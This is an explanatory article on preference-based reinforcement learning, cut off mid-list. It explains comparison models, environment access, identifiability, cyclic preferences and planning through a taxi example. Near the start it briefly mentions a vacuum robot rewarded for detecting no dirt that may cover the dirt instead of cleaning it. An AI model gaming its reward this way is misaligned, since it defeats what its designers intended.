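# Optimisation methods for learning from preference feedback in discrete and continuous environments

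## What does it mean to learn from comparisons in a known or unknown environment?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from judgements that one course of behaviour is better than another. In standard reinforcement learning, the algorithm instead receives a numerical reward after every action and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Someone has to write the rule that sets these rewards, and the rule often has unintended results. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no more dirt, and so may cover the dirt instead of removing it. Another of its examples is cancer treatment, where a patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad. Standard algorithms cannot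 handle an infinite penalty, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one. Comparisons avoid this because a doctor who could never put a number on a course of treatment can often say which of two went better.

An optimiser is a procedure that turns such comparative judgements into a rule for acting. Which optimiser works depends on the environment and on how much the learning algorithm (the learner) has to find out about it.

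### States, actions and returns

One example of an environment is the town in which a driverless taxi carries the same passenger every morning. The state describes the present situation, which here is the junction where the taxi stands. The actions are the turns it can make. The transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Here, a left turn at the station leads to the bridge with probability 0.9 and to the ring road with probability 0.1, because the police sometimes close the bridge. The states, actions and transition model together make up a Markov decision process, or simply the environment. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

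One run from home to office is an episode. The junctions and turns along the way, in order, form a trajectory:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n)$$

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may be probabilistic, such as "at the station, turn left nine times in ten".

None of this says what a good trip is. The usual assumption is that the passenger's judgements reflect a hidden reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, which nobody observes. Its sum over the trajectory is the return:

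$$R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$$

The value of a policy is its average return over all the trajectories it might produce, and the best policy has the highest value. Many definitions, including the one in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The methods in the 2017 survey score trajectories without the discount, because a human judge should not have to account for it.

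### From judgements to probabilities

A comparison can concern two actions in the same state, two states, or two whole trajectories, and these place different demands on the person judging. A passenger can compare two finished trips from having taken them, but to judge whether turning left at the station is better than turning right, she has to foresee the rest of both journeys. Wirth and colleagues therefore rate trajectory comparisons as the least demanding for people in their 2017 survey. The algorithm, however, must then work out which turns made one trip worse. If one trip begins at home and the other at the airport, the passenger's preference may also reflect the starting point more than the driving, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm at the time that could handle this.

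Judges are inconsistent, so most methods model the probability of a preference. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item has a positive strength $w$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. For trajectories, the strength is the exponential of the return:

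$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in returns. If two trips have equal returns, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the better trip a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The scale of the returns therefore reflects how decisive the judge is. Some versions make this explicit by multiplying the returns by a constant β, as with the simulated judges in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024).

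Under this model, odds multiply. If the passenger prefers trip A to trip B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, she prefers A to C at 6 to 1. A derivation from 1955, which Hamilton and colleagues retrace, shows the converse, that assuming odds multiply in this way leads to the Bradley–Terry model. The assumption is mathematically tidy, but real passengers' preferences need not satisfy it. The exact shape of the curve matters less than one might expect, since the main alternative, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, usually gives very similar fits.

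The formula does not require a finite list of states. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) use it where states and actions both vary continuously in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the hidden reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Finding the weights that make the observed judgements most probable is then ordinary logistic regression, which standard software solves efficiently. These weights give a learned reward, an estimate that an optimiser can use in place of the hidden one.

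A judge can also rank several trajectories at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all $K$, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With $\tau_{(1)}$ in first place and $\tau_{(K)}$ in last, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(\tau_{(1)} \succ \cdots \succ \tau_{(K)}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\tau_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R(\tau_{(j)})}}$$

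For three trips with returns 2, 1 and 0, the correct order has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49. With two trips, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) notes.

A ranking of five items implies ten pairwise comparisons, which one can feed to a Bradley–Terry model. This wastes information in theory, but the loss is hard to detect in practice. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a vision-language model rank images of a simulated robot arm working on three tasks, then trained one reward model on the whole rankings and another on the implied pairs. One of nine matched tests favoured the whole rankings (26% against 7% success at pressing a button), but the difference was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. With five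 runs per setting, they could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Wirth and colleagues had already noted that, although a ranking contains more information than a single comparison, it is unclear whether human judges can supply the extra information reliably.

### Discrete, continuous, stochastic

Environments can be simple or complex in at least three ways, and the same environment can be simple in some and complex in others.

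States are discrete if one can list them, like junctions, and continuous if they vary smoothly, like the taxi's exact position and speed. A learner can keep a table with one entry per discrete state, but when states are continuous it has to generalise from those it has met to others nearby. A table can be just as unhelpful for discrete states if there are too many of them. Li (2025) points out in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that a learner in a large enough state space may never meet the same state twice.

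Actions can also be discrete, such as three possible turns, or continuous, such as any steering angle. The learner can score each of the three turns and take the best, but to choose the best steering angle it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. States and actions need to be considered separately, because a method may handle continuous states but not continuous actions. For example, one method in the 2017 survey trains a classifier for every pair of actions to predict which is better in a given state. A neural network can do this for states it has never seen, so the states may be continuous, but the actions have to form a short list.

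The remaining distinction is between deterministic and stochastic transitions. Transitions are deterministic if an action in a given state always has the same result, and stochastic if the result depends partly on chance. With stochastic transitions, a comparison of two trips reflects both the quality of the driving and the state of the bridge that morning.

Chance differs from ignorance. A backgammon player knows the exact probabilities of the dice but cannot predict the next roll. A visitor to a strange building does not know its layout, even though the corridors never move.

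### Four kinds of access

The learner knows most about the environment when it has the transition model itself, as a table or a formula. It can then compute the consequences of any turn without moving the taxi. An optimiser that uses a transition model to predict results before choosing is called a planner. Methods that rely on a transition model, whether supplied or estimated by the learner, are model-based, while those that learn from experienced trajectories without one are model-free.

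The learner may instead have a generative model, a simulator that it can reset to any state. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns one randomly drawn next state, so the learner sees samples rather than transition probabilities. A weaker version, the local simulator, can be reset only to states that the learner has already visited. According to *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023), most simulators can easily provide local access by saving their state, while access to every state is used mainly in theoretical work.

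If the taxi can learn only from ordinary episodes, it starts from home each morning. It has to drive to the harbour to learn about it, so if its policy never takes it there, it will never learn whether it should go. Most physical machines have the same limitation. Katkuri and colleagues allowed their simulated arm only one new trajectory per round because, on a real robot, an identical starting state is hard to reproduce and early trial runs can be dangerous.

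The strictest case is learning only from stored data, such as a file of old trips, with no new driving. If no recorded trip passes the harbour, the learner cannot learn about that area.

A learner with the environment's equations can build a simulator, and one with a simulator can run ordinary episodes, but the reverse is not true in either case. The type of access also affects what can be learned. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) studied the search for the best policy in a given set when there are very many states and the set may not contain the true optimum. They proved that neither a local simulator nor a supply of well-spread starting states is enough on its own to make this feasible in general. With both, they found an algorithm that succeeds in environments where a few underlying situations generate all the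 varied observations, provided the starting states cover those environments well enough. Their learner sees numerical rewards, which it could use to generate Bradley–Terry comparisons itself, so the negative results also apply to learning from comparisons.

### Two budgets and two yardsticks

A learner in this field uses both environment steps and comparisons. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts them separately because comparisons come from people and are usually harder to obtain. The two also provide different information. Even when nobody judges the steps, the learner can use them to find out how the environment responds to its actions.

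In the robot arm experiment, three ways of collecting judgements used the same number of environment steps but very different numbers of calls to the vision-language model, so reporting only the steps would have hidden this difference. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, in 200 rounds of 500, and the first 18 rounds used no judgements. Over the remaining rounds, ranking three images once per round took 182 calls, making four pairwise comparisons per round took 728, and an older procedure that asks for a written analysis before each verdict took 1,456. The average success rates at opening a drawer were 49%, 89% and 92%, respectively. Ranking looks much worse, but with five runs per method the differences were not statistically significant.

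Sample complexity is one of two common ways to score a learner against these budgets. It is the amount of data the learner needs before it can return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Learning from comparisons requires two such numbers, one for steps and one for judgements. Even step counts need care when comparing results, because Li counts a single transition as a sample for a generative model or stored data, but a whole episode for the other kinds of access.

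Regret is the total return lost during learning, compared with always using the best policy. In the version of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the learner runs two policies $\pi_t$ and $\pi'_t$ in each round, obtains a trajectory from each, and may then ask for a comparison:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V^* - \frac{V(\pi_t) + V(\pi'_t)}{2} \right)$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $V(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$. Regret is a suitable measure for a taxi carrying passengers, because every bad trip counts. In a simulator, bad trips use only computing time, so the quality of the final policy matters most, and low regret does not directly guarantee it.

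Reducing regret can require more comparisons. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) carries over a lower bound from one-step problems, under which any learner that keeps its regret over $T$ episodes to the order of $T^{1-\beta}$ must, in some environment, ask for at least the order of $T^{2\beta}$ comparisons. Ignoring constants, a regret of about 1,000 over 10,000 episodes requires about 100 comparisons, while a regret of about 100 requires about 10,000, or one per episode.

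### The requirements of 2017

Wirth and colleagues complained that most publications did not state the assumptions their algorithms needed, so they listed them. Their overview covers fifteen methods or small families of methods and six possible requirements.

| Requirement | In the taxi example | Entries with this requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete states | A finite list of junctions | 2 |
| Discrete actions | A finite list of turns | 3 |
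| Known transition model | The probability of every next junction, in advance | 6, plus 2 that accept free starting states instead |
| Stored samples | A large archive of past trips | 1, which accepts a parametric policy instead |
| Parametric policy | A driving rule with a fixed set of adjustable numbers | 4, plus 1 that accepts stored samples instead |
| Free choice of starting state | Test drives from any junction | 2, which accept a known model instead |

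Over half of the entries needed either a known model or the freedom to start in any state, which in practice usually means a simulator. These requirements suited board games, where the rules are the transition model, and motion planning for robot arms, where engineers had good equations. They excluded most problems in which nobody can write down the effects of actions.

A 2016 method by Wirth and others and a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues had none of the requirements on the list. Christiano's group trained deep neural networks on comparisons of simulated robots and Atari games. Their method still needed several hundred comparisons, while typical methods of the time solved small textbook problems with 5 to 40. The list does not record how many comparisons a method needs, or whether transitions are deterministic or stochastic.

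### A two-action example

Chance should have its own column, as a very small environment shows. The taxi stands at a single junction and has two actions, each of which ends the trip. "Safe" takes the main road and always gives a return of 1.5. "Risky" takes a short cut over a level crossing. With probability 0.3 the crossing is open and the return is 6; otherwise the taxi waits for a long goods train and the return is 0. States and actions are discrete, and the transitions after "Risky" are stochastic. Xu and colleagues use a pair of policies with the same structure, where one earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and the other always earns 0.01.

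The passenger compares finished trips, so she judges how each trip turned out, not how likely that outcome was. The learner receives her judgments but not the returns 1.5, 6 and 0. It has the probability 0.3 only if it has the transition model.

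## What can comparisons reveal, and what should then be optimised?

The learner receives the passenger's judgements as a list of preferred and rejected trips. To turn the list into a policy, the learner fits some quantity to it, and the choice of quantity limits which optimisers can be used. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues covers five such quantities.

### Five quantities to fit

| Fitted quantity | In the taxi example | Who works out which steps mattered | Optimiser it permits |
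|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | A score for each turn at each junction | The algorithm | Any standard reinforcement learning method or planner |
| Return per trajectory | One score for the whole trip | Nobody | A search over complete trips or policies |
| Long-term value per state | A score for being at a junction, counting the rest of the trip | The judge | Looking one step ahead with a transition model |
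| Relation between actions | Whether left beats right at the station | The judge | A vote among the available actions |
| Ranking of policies | Whether one driving rule beats another | Nobody | A search that keeps the winning policies |

The third column concerns credit assignment, which means working out which steps led to the judgement. If the passenger prefers Monday's trip to Tuesday's, the reason may be a single turn out of twenty.

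An algorithm that fits a reward per step finds that turn by combining many comparisons. A turn that appears often in preferred trips and rarely in rejected ones gets a high score. These scores do not depend on the transition model, so if the police close the bridge permanently, the learner can keep the reward and compute a new policy. But the method assumes that the state contains everything the judge cares about. If the passenger hates passing the station twice, but the state records only the current junction, no reward per step can represent that preference.

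A return per trajectory can express a preference that depends on the whole trip, because the score need not be a sum over steps. However, the return does not show which turn to change, so the optimiser has to generate complete trips or policies and score each one.

If the learner fits a long-term value for each state, the judge has to do the long-term reasoning. She must say whether it is better to be at the harbour or at the station, considering everything that may follow. The learner then takes the turn that leads to the highest expected state value, which it can compute exactly only with a transition model. The values assume that the bridge is open, so they become wrong if it closes.

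Comparing actions also requires the judge to foresee what follows. In 2012, Fürnkranz and others made this easier by using a policy to finish the run after each candidate action, so that the judge could see sample outcomes. Judgements about immediate effects alone are hard to use. A learner that knows only that left is more pleasant at the station cannot work out whether going left justifies a worse turn at the bridge.

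Methods that rank policies treat each driving rule as a unit. The learner cannot reuse a comparison between two rules to assess a third, so these methods need many comparisons.

### From judgements to reward weights

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and speed bumps, the logistic regression mentioned earlier works as follows. Let $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The return of a trip is then $\theta \cdot \psi(\tau)$, where $\psi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the way. For the $i$-th comparison, let $x_i$ be the features of the preferred trip minus those of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the observed judgement is $1/(1+e^{-\theta \cdot x_i})$. If the passenger makes each judgement independently, the probability of the whole list is the product of these terms. Maximising it is the same as minimising its negative logarithm:

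$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x_i}\right)$$

This function is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a minimum that is only local. Its gradient is $-\sum_i (1-p_i)\,x_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the current weights give to judgement $i$. A judgement therefore barely changes the weights when $p_i$ is close to 1, and changes them more as $p_i$ falls.

Many methods from before 2017 used the loss of the ranking support vector machine (ranking SVM) instead:

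$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - \theta \cdot x_i)$$

The ranking-SVM loss penalises a comparison until the preferred trip leads by 1. It differs from the logistic loss when a passenger's choices are inconsistent. If she prefers trip A to trip B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the logistic loss is lowest when A leads by log(60/40), or 0.41. If she prefers A in 99 of 100, it is lowest at a lead of 4.6. The ranking-SVM loss is lowest at a lead of 1 in both cases, so minimising it reveals which trip she prefers more often, but not how often she prefers it.

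### Rankings of several trajectories

The learner can fit each ranking of $K$ items whole or split it into pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both estimates converge to the true weights if the Plackett–Luce model holds. The whole-ranking estimate varies less when there are enough data. Their guarantees for limited data are weaker for whole rankings, whose error bound grows with $K^2$ while the bound for pairs does not, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

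Earlier bounds for learning from rankings became worse as the number of ranked actions, $K$, grew, even though a learner could always ignore all but two of them. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, found an algorithm whose bound improves with $K$. It applies to one-step problems with a linear reward, and in each round the learner asks for a ranking of the actions it is most uncertain about on average. After $T$ rounds, the final policy falls short of the best policy by at most the order of $d/\sqrt{KT}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so ranking eight actions instead of two halves the bound. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$.

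In their experiments, splitting the rankings into pairs was faster and gave better results than using the whole-ranking likelihood. Katkuri and colleagues also found no reliable advantage for whole rankings in their robot arm experiment.

The benefit of showing more options depends on how much of the order the judge reports. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) proves that the lowest achievable regret falls as the judge ranks more of the top places, but does not depend on how many options the learner may show. In simulated driving and lunar landing, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five. People can also judge only a limited number of options, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice to show them no more than seven.

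Longer rankings are most attractive when trajectories are harder to collect than judgements, as *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) points out for robotics. The learner still has to choose which trajectories to show together, and 100 trajectories give about 75 million possible sets of five. The method in *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) selects sets that together leave the least uncertainty about the weights, and searches only a random sample of the possible sets at each step.

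### Rewards that comparisons cannot separate

Even unlimited data leave some rewards indistinguishable. If the learner adds a constant $c$ to the reward of every step, the difference between the returns of two trajectories with $n_1$ and $n_2$ steps becomes

$$R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2) + c\,(n_1 - n_2)$$

When the trajectories are equally long, the constant cancels out and every predicted preference stays the same, but the best policy may change. Suppose the passenger only wants to arrive quickly, so the hidden reward is −1 for each turn until the taxi reaches the office. She compares five-turn clips taken from the middle of trips. Every clip has a return of −5, so she is indifferent between them, but a reward of +1 per turn would explain her indifference equally well. The best policy takes the shortest route if the reward is −1 per turn, but keeps driving and never reaches the office if it is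 +1.

Comparing complete trips of different lengths would reveal the constant, but many methods fix it by convention instead. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero. This gives the estimator a unique answer, and it does no harm in their setting because all episodes have the same length. If every junction and turn had its own weight, the same convention would assign zero to every step of the taxi's trip, leaving the taxi with no incentive for reaching its destination.

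Gaps in the comparisons have a similar effect. If the passenger compares northern routes only with each other, and southern routes only with each other, the learner cannot tell which group is better. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two main influences on how much data a learner needs, which are how the comparisons connect the items and how decisively the judge prefers one item to another. A learner that uses features may still be able to tell which group is better, but only if the compared trips differ in the features that matter. If both trips in every pair have the same number of speed bumps, the learner cannot determine the weight on speed bumps.

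Other ambiguities are harmless. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), judges who compare expected returns cannot reveal how a random reward varies around its mean, but a learner that maximises expected return needs only the mean.

The ambiguity in the five-turn clips depends on the assumption that the passenger judges the return within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best decisions. With deterministic transitions, this shortfall is

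$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[ R(\tau) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. (They call it regret, but it concerns one stretch of behaviour, not the whole of learning.) In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher return so far, yet most people would prefer the second. Five-turn clips are also informative under this model, because a turn away from the office has a positive shortfall and a turn along the best route has none.

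Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward with the same best policies as the hidden one. The return model can fail to do so if judges never err, if trajectories vary in length, or if each segment has only one step. In a grid world with deterministic transitions, their model also predicted people's preferences better and led to better policies. However, it requires the judge to recognise a good decision and the algorithm to estimate $V^*$ for a reward it is still learning.

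### Order and magnitude

The two-action example shows how a judge who never errs can leave the learner unable to identify the better action. She prefers a trip through the open crossing to the main road, and the main road to a wait for the goods train. The learner thus obtains the order of the returns 6, 1.5 and 0, but not their values. The crossing is open with probability 0.3, so "Risky" is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which is more than the 1.5 for "Safe". If the open crossing were worth 4 instead of 6, the order would be the same, but "Risky" would be worth only 1.2. Even if the learner knows the probability, it cannot distinguish these cases from error-free comparisons between finished trips, however many it receives.

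A passenger who errs in the way that the Bradley–Terry model assumes provides more information. Against the main road, she prefers the open crossing with frequency 0.989 and the wait with frequency 0.182. The learner can invert the logistic function to recover the differences in return:

$$\log\frac{0.989}{0.011} \approx 4.5, \qquad \log\frac{0.182}{0.818} \approx -1.5$$

"Risky" is therefore better by 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.3, which is exactly the gap between 1.8 and 1.5.

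The calculation is sensitive to small errors in the estimated frequencies. "Risky" is better only if the open crossing leads the main road by more than 3.5, which corresponds to being preferred in 97.1% of comparisons. The learner therefore has to distinguish an error rate of 1.1% from one of 2.9%. In 100 comparisons, the passenger has a one-in-three chance of making no errors, in which case the fitted difference is infinite.

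The answer also depends on the assumed shape of the errors. If the learner uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, the same frequencies give differences of 2.29 and −0.91. The units are arbitrary, so what matters is that the ratio has fallen from 3 to about 2.5. When the crossing is open with probability 0.3, "Risky" is the better choice under both models. At 0.27, "Risky" is still better under the logistic model, but "Safe" is better under the normal model. The choice of model can therefore change the action, even though the two fit most data about equally well.

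With deterministic transitions, each fixed choice of actions from a given start produces a single trajectory, so the learner only needs to find the highest-ranked one. If transitions are stochastic, the learner usually has to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large gain, so it needs to know the sizes of the loss and gain as well as their order. Here, information about size comes entirely from an assumption about the judge's errors. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) represents the size of these errors as a temperature in the Plackett–Luce model. As the temperature approaches zero, the judge becomes perfectly reliable and the comparisons reveal only the order.

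Knowing only the order of the rewards is sometimes enough to compare two policies. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) counts how often, on average, each policy obtains a reward at or above each level. If one policy's count is at least as high as the other's at every level, it is at least as good under any reward values that keep the same order. This test cannot rank the taxi's two options, because "Safe" always reaches 1.5 or better and "Risky" does so only 30% of the time, but only "Risky" ever reaches 6.

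Judges can also report more directly how much better one option is. Yu and colleagues describe methods in which judges say whether an option is slightly or significantly better, and the learner adjusts the Bradley–Terry model accordingly. This approach requires an assumption about what "significantly" means instead of one about errors.

One can also ask the passenger to compare gambles. If the passenger is indifferent between the main road and a short cut that is open with probability 0.25, then the difference in return between an open crossing and the wait is four times the difference between the main road and the wait. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that, under certain conditions, preferences among gambles determine returns except for their scale and zero point. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr,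 Panangaden and Precup, 2023) applies this theorem to trajectories. This method works even if the passenger makes no errors, but the passenger has to understand the probabilities.

### Preferences that run in a circle

People can have circular preferences, which a hidden return cannot produce. Suppose a passenger chooses whichever of two routes is better on at least two of three criteria: speed, comfort and price. Route A ranks first for speed, second for comfort and third for price. B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. She then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A majority vote among three passengers who each care about only one criterion, a different one for each, would produce the same circle.

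When returns are random, preferences between policies can form a cycle even if a single judge always prefers the higher return. Suppose three policies each produce one of three equally likely returns: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. Each policy averages 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings of returns.

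A learner can still fit the Bradley–Terry model to circular preferences. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the logistic loss selects the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The ranking can therefore depend on how often each pair was compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are equal. If the pair A and B is ten times as common as each of the others, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, even though C usually beats A.

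An alternative is to change the definition of the best choice. Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60%, and C beats A 60%. No route beats both others. The Borda winner, which has the highest average win rate, is A with 65%, although C beats it. A von Neumann winner is a mixture that no alternative beats more than half the time. Here it selects A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. Against A, for example, it wins

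$$\tfrac{1}{6}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.6) = 0.5$$

As Weng explains, the minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that such a mixture exists. The taxi draws one policy at random before setting off and follows it for the whole trip.

This criterion measures how often an action wins, but not by how much. In the two-action example, "Safe" wins 58% of comparisons with "Risky", so it is the von Neumann winner despite its lower value. Methods that optimise win rates therefore favour "Safe", while those that maximise return favour "Risky".

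Comparing whole trajectories becomes difficult in long tasks, where the best choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) instead compares single steps, each a state and an action, and averages these preferences according to how often each policy takes each step in the long run. The paper proves that, in finite environments where every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states, some policy that depends only on the present state, but may choose its action at random, does at least as well as any alternative.

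Linear programming can find it efficiently. With 20 junctions and three turns at each, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but the program needs only 81 variables and 141 constraints. However, this formulation uses preferences between single steps, so it cannot represent an objection to the trip as a whole, such as passing the station twice.

They also tested a neural-network version on 13 simulated control tasks with episodes of up to 2,048 steps. They concluded that it learns significantly more efficiently than an earlier method by Swamy and others, but their evidence is weaker than that. They counted 12 of the 13 tasks in its favour because its confidence interval was above the other method's or overlapped it, and an overlap is compatible with a tie. Only two of the tasks had circular preferences.

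### When a best policy exists

A best policy may also not exist when preferences contain no cycles. A counterexample in the 2023 paper by Colaço Carr and colleagues carries over to the taxi. Suppose the passenger wants as few left turns as possible, unless the trip is certain to begin with a green light, in which case she wants as many as possible. Before departure the light is uncertain, so the best plan has no left turns. If the light then turns green, the best continuation is to turn left at every opportunity. No policy is best both before and after the light changes, even though the passenger can rank all possible plans without contradiction.

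Her preferences lack consistency, which requires that if plan B is at least as good as plan A, then a gamble between B and some plan C is at least as good as the same gamble with A in place of B. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations, Colaço Carr and colleagues proved that a complete, transitive and consistent ranking of all gambles guarantees that a deterministic best policy exists, even if the transitions depend on the whole history.

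The ranking need not correspond to any reward. For example, a doctor may choose the treatment with the lowest risk of death and consider comfort only when the risks are equal. No finite reward can represent her ranking, because it would let enough extra comfort justify a tiny extra risk of death. Her preferences are still consistent, so a best policy exists. An optimiser can find it by working backwards from the last step and comparing gambles directly instead of adding up rewards.

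## How is a policy computed when states are finite and transitions are known?

A learner that has fitted a reward to the passenger's comparisons, and also has the full table of transition probabilities, needs neither the passenger nor the taxi to work out a policy. It faces an ordinary planning problem. The standard solution is value iteration, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s and which works backwards from the end of the trip. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest expected learned return that the taxi can still collect from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, and set $V_0(s) = 0$. The Bellman update computes each set of values from the one before:

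$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[ \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \right]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $P$ is the transition model. The policy takes whichever action attains the maximum.

To put the two-action example in this form, treat the main road, the open crossing and the wait as three states, each with one remaining action that collects the return. Suppose the learner has fitted the returns exactly. The first update gives these states the values 1.5, 6 and 0. The second update compares the two actions at the junction:

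$$\text{Safe: } 1 \times 1.5 = 1.5, \qquad \text{Risky: } 0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 0 = 1.8$$

The computed policy therefore takes "Risky".

On longer trips, each update extends the calculation back by one junction. Suppose every turn has a reward of −1, and earlier updates gave the rest of the trip a value of −4 from the bridge, −14 from the ring road and −6 from the market. A left turn at the station, which leads to the bridge with probability 0.9 and to the ring road otherwise, is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−14) = −6. A right turn to the market is worth −7. The station gets the higher of the two values, −6, and the next update uses it to value the junctions that lead there. With 20 junctions, three turns and 30 steps, the computation takes at most 36,000 multiplications, although there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies.

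Even with exact planning, the computed policy can be suboptimal if the learned reward is inaccurate. If the learned reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, the policy's expected total true reward over $H$ steps can be up to $2H\varepsilon$ below that of the best policy.

### Looking one or two steps ahead

If the learner has fitted a long-term value $U(s)$ to the passenger's judgements of junctions, it uses the model for only a single step:

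$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s')$$

There is nothing to iterate, because $U$ already includes the future.

For decades, chess annotators have graded positions with symbols that range from a decisive advantage for White, through equal chances, to a decisive advantage for Black. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues describe this notation in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). A position marked "White is better" is clearly preferable for White to an equal one, although the symbols do not give White's probability of winning. In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (2012), Wirth and Fürnkranz extracted comparisons between positions from a large database of annotated games and used them to set the weights of a function that evaluates positions.

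In *Preference learning for move prediction and evaluation function approximation in Othello* (2014), Runarsson and Lucas compared preference learning with three alternatives on the board game Othello, using the same features for each method. The alternatives were temporal-difference learning, which estimates the expected result from each position; a classifier that picks moves directly; and a Bradley–Terry model. They found that high performance depended critically on how they applied preference learning.

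Chess and Othello suit one-step planning because each move leads to one known position. The sum above has a single term, so the learner only has to rank the positions correctly. With stochastic transitions, a correct ranking is not enough. In the two-action example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 for the wait, the main road and the open crossing reproduce every comparison, but make "Risky" worth 0.6 and "Safe" worth 1.

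A 2012 method by Sugiyama and others compares whole trajectories but still looks only a short way ahead. It gives every transition a score $U(s,s')$, a weighted sum of features. In the form that Wirth and colleagues present, the score of an action is

$$U(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \left[ U(s,s') + \max_{a'} \sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s',a')\, U(s',s'') \right]$$

For each action, the learner averages the transition scores over the states the action may lead to, then adds the best score it can expect from one further step. This requires the transition model and a short list of actions. Anything more than two steps away affects the choice only if an earlier transition's score already reflects it. For example, the learner would miss a traffic jam at the third junction unless the comparisons had lowered the score of a transition on the way there.

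The weights come from minimising a loss that counts the comparisons in which the preferred trajectory does not outscore the other by a fixed margin. Wirth and colleagues point out that this count is hard to minimise and gives narrow and large misses the same penalty.

### Learning from simulated continuations

If there are too many states to update one by one, the learner can use the model as a simulator. Fürnkranz and colleagues do so in preference-based approximate policy iteration, which works as follows:

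1. Choose a set of sample states and start with a random policy.
2. In each sample state, try every available action several times. After that one action, the current policy finishes the run. Such a simulated continuation is called a roll-out.
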